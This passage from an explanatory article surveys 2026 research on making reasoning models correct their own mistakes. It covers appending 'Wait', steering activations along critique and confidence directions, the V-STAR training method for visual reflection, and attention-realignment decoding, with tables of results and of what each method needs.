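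Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two smaller models that separates errors in the user's message from errors in the model's reply. Steering the models along this direction made them more likely to correct their own text. The effect of "Wait" was largely independent of the direction, so the word doesn't work simply by making the model treat its reply as someone else's.

Models trained to reason already write "Wait" often, which leaves less room for improvement from adding it. When von Recum and colleagues added the word after a wrong step, scores rose by only about one point. Phan and colleagues appended it each time a model tried to stop reasoning, and accuracy on problems with planted errors rose for all four models. Steering with the critique vector raised accuracy further.

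One of their examples shows why the word "Wait" alone may not be enough. Bailey gets $5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with $100. The planted error gave 5 × 8 as 30, so the model concluded that she had started with $70. After "Wait", it checked that 70 + 30 makes 100 and declared its answer correct. This check reused the false value, so it could only confirm the result. With steering, the model instead rechecked the multiplication, found that 5 × 8 is 40 and corrected the answer to $60.

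### Making a model less confident

Developers can also make a model reconsider by changing its internal confidence. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace, but roughly 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer.

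After each proposal, the researchers asked the model for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations at low confidence from those at high confidence to get a direction. Removing this direction just after a proposal made a word such as "Wait" or "But" 36 to 42 percentage points more likely to come next, and adding it made such a word 22 to 34 points less likely.

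Continuous steering toward higher confidence, starting from a proposal in the middle of the trace, shortened the rest of the trace by about 1,300 tokens, while steering toward lower confidence lengthened it by up to about 2,500. Accuracy hardly changed in either direction, so most of the added or removed backtracking made no difference to the answer. Kang and colleagues had found the same for reflection after a first answer. Lowering a model's confidence is not enough to reduce the persistence of hallucinations if the model then repeats the same check.

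### Reflection that doesn't look again

Models that reason about images can recheck the picture instead of their own text, but often don't. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma et al., 2026) examined reasoning traces on questions about everyday scenes and visual mathematics. More than 70% of the errors came right after a transition word, such as "However" or "Therefore", where the model was highly uncertain about its next token. Attention to the image also tended to be low at these points.

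The models reflected unprompted in only four of 63 sampled cases. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, the models corrected the error in eight of 72 cases (11%). Even when a model wrote "Let me check", its attention to the image did not recover, which Qian and colleagues call pseudo-reflection.

Low attention to an image alone doesn't prove that a model isn't using it, because earlier tokens may already carry the information the model needs. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) also reports that attention to the image weakened during incorrect traces but was still higher than in correct ones. The target and timing of attention may matter more than its total amount.

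Qian and colleagues' remedy, V-STAR, changes the model's weights by forcing it to reflect during training. After a response that contains a transition word, the system sometimes inserts an instruction to reflect, and the model continues. If the final answer is right, the system deletes the instruction and trains the model on the remaining text, so that the model learns to reflect without being told. A separate reward encourages the model to attend to the image when it is highly uncertain.

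| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | Geometry3K (geometry) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 59.2% |
| Reward for right answers | 69.7% | 62.4% |
| Attention reward added | 71.7% | 67.3% |
| Forced reflection added | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| Both added | 72.6% | 68.9% |

After training, the model's attention to the image rebounded when it reflected. But Qian and colleagues did not repeat the correction test, so it is unclear whether the model now corrects more than 11% of its errors or makes fewer errors.

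*Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* aims for a similar effect without training. It monitors the model's uncertainty during generation and redirects attention to the image when a hallucination seems likely.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs while the model writes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the variance | A stronger model and both models' token probabilities | When the two models disagree sharply |
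| Critique steering | Access to activations and a vector calculated beforehand | At every token |
| Confidence steering | Access to activations and a direction calculated beforehand | From a proposed answer or from the start |
| Appending "Wait" | The ability to add text to the trace | At a chosen point or when the model tries to stop |
| V-STAR | Nothing extra after training | Whenever the model has learned to reflect |

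People who use a model through a company's website or API usually can't change its activations. They may not be able to add "Wait" either, because most closed models don't let users write part of the model's reply, which is why Tsui worked mainly with open models. The companies that run the models don't have these restrictions, and for them adding "Wait" and steering activations require little computation beyond generating the extra tokens.

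Choosing when to intervene is harder. Steering at every token avoids the choice but also affects correct steps. In Theron's experiment, lowering stated confidence at an error helped the model, but lowering it at a correct step could reduce accuracy by more than 20 points.

The model's own uncertainty is a convenient trigger for intervening, but it falls again within about a token of the start of a false claim, and it may never rise if the model is confidently wrong. Qian and colleagues' 70% figure doesn't show how often an uncertain transition leads to an error, which determines the number of false alarms. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) monitors individual parts of the network for signs that reasoning has drifted, and corrects those parts only when such signs appear. It outperformed constant steering on reasoning benchmarks with Llama, Gemma and GPT-OSS models. This supports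 acting selectively, although the higher benchmark scores could come from preventing errors as well as recovering from them.
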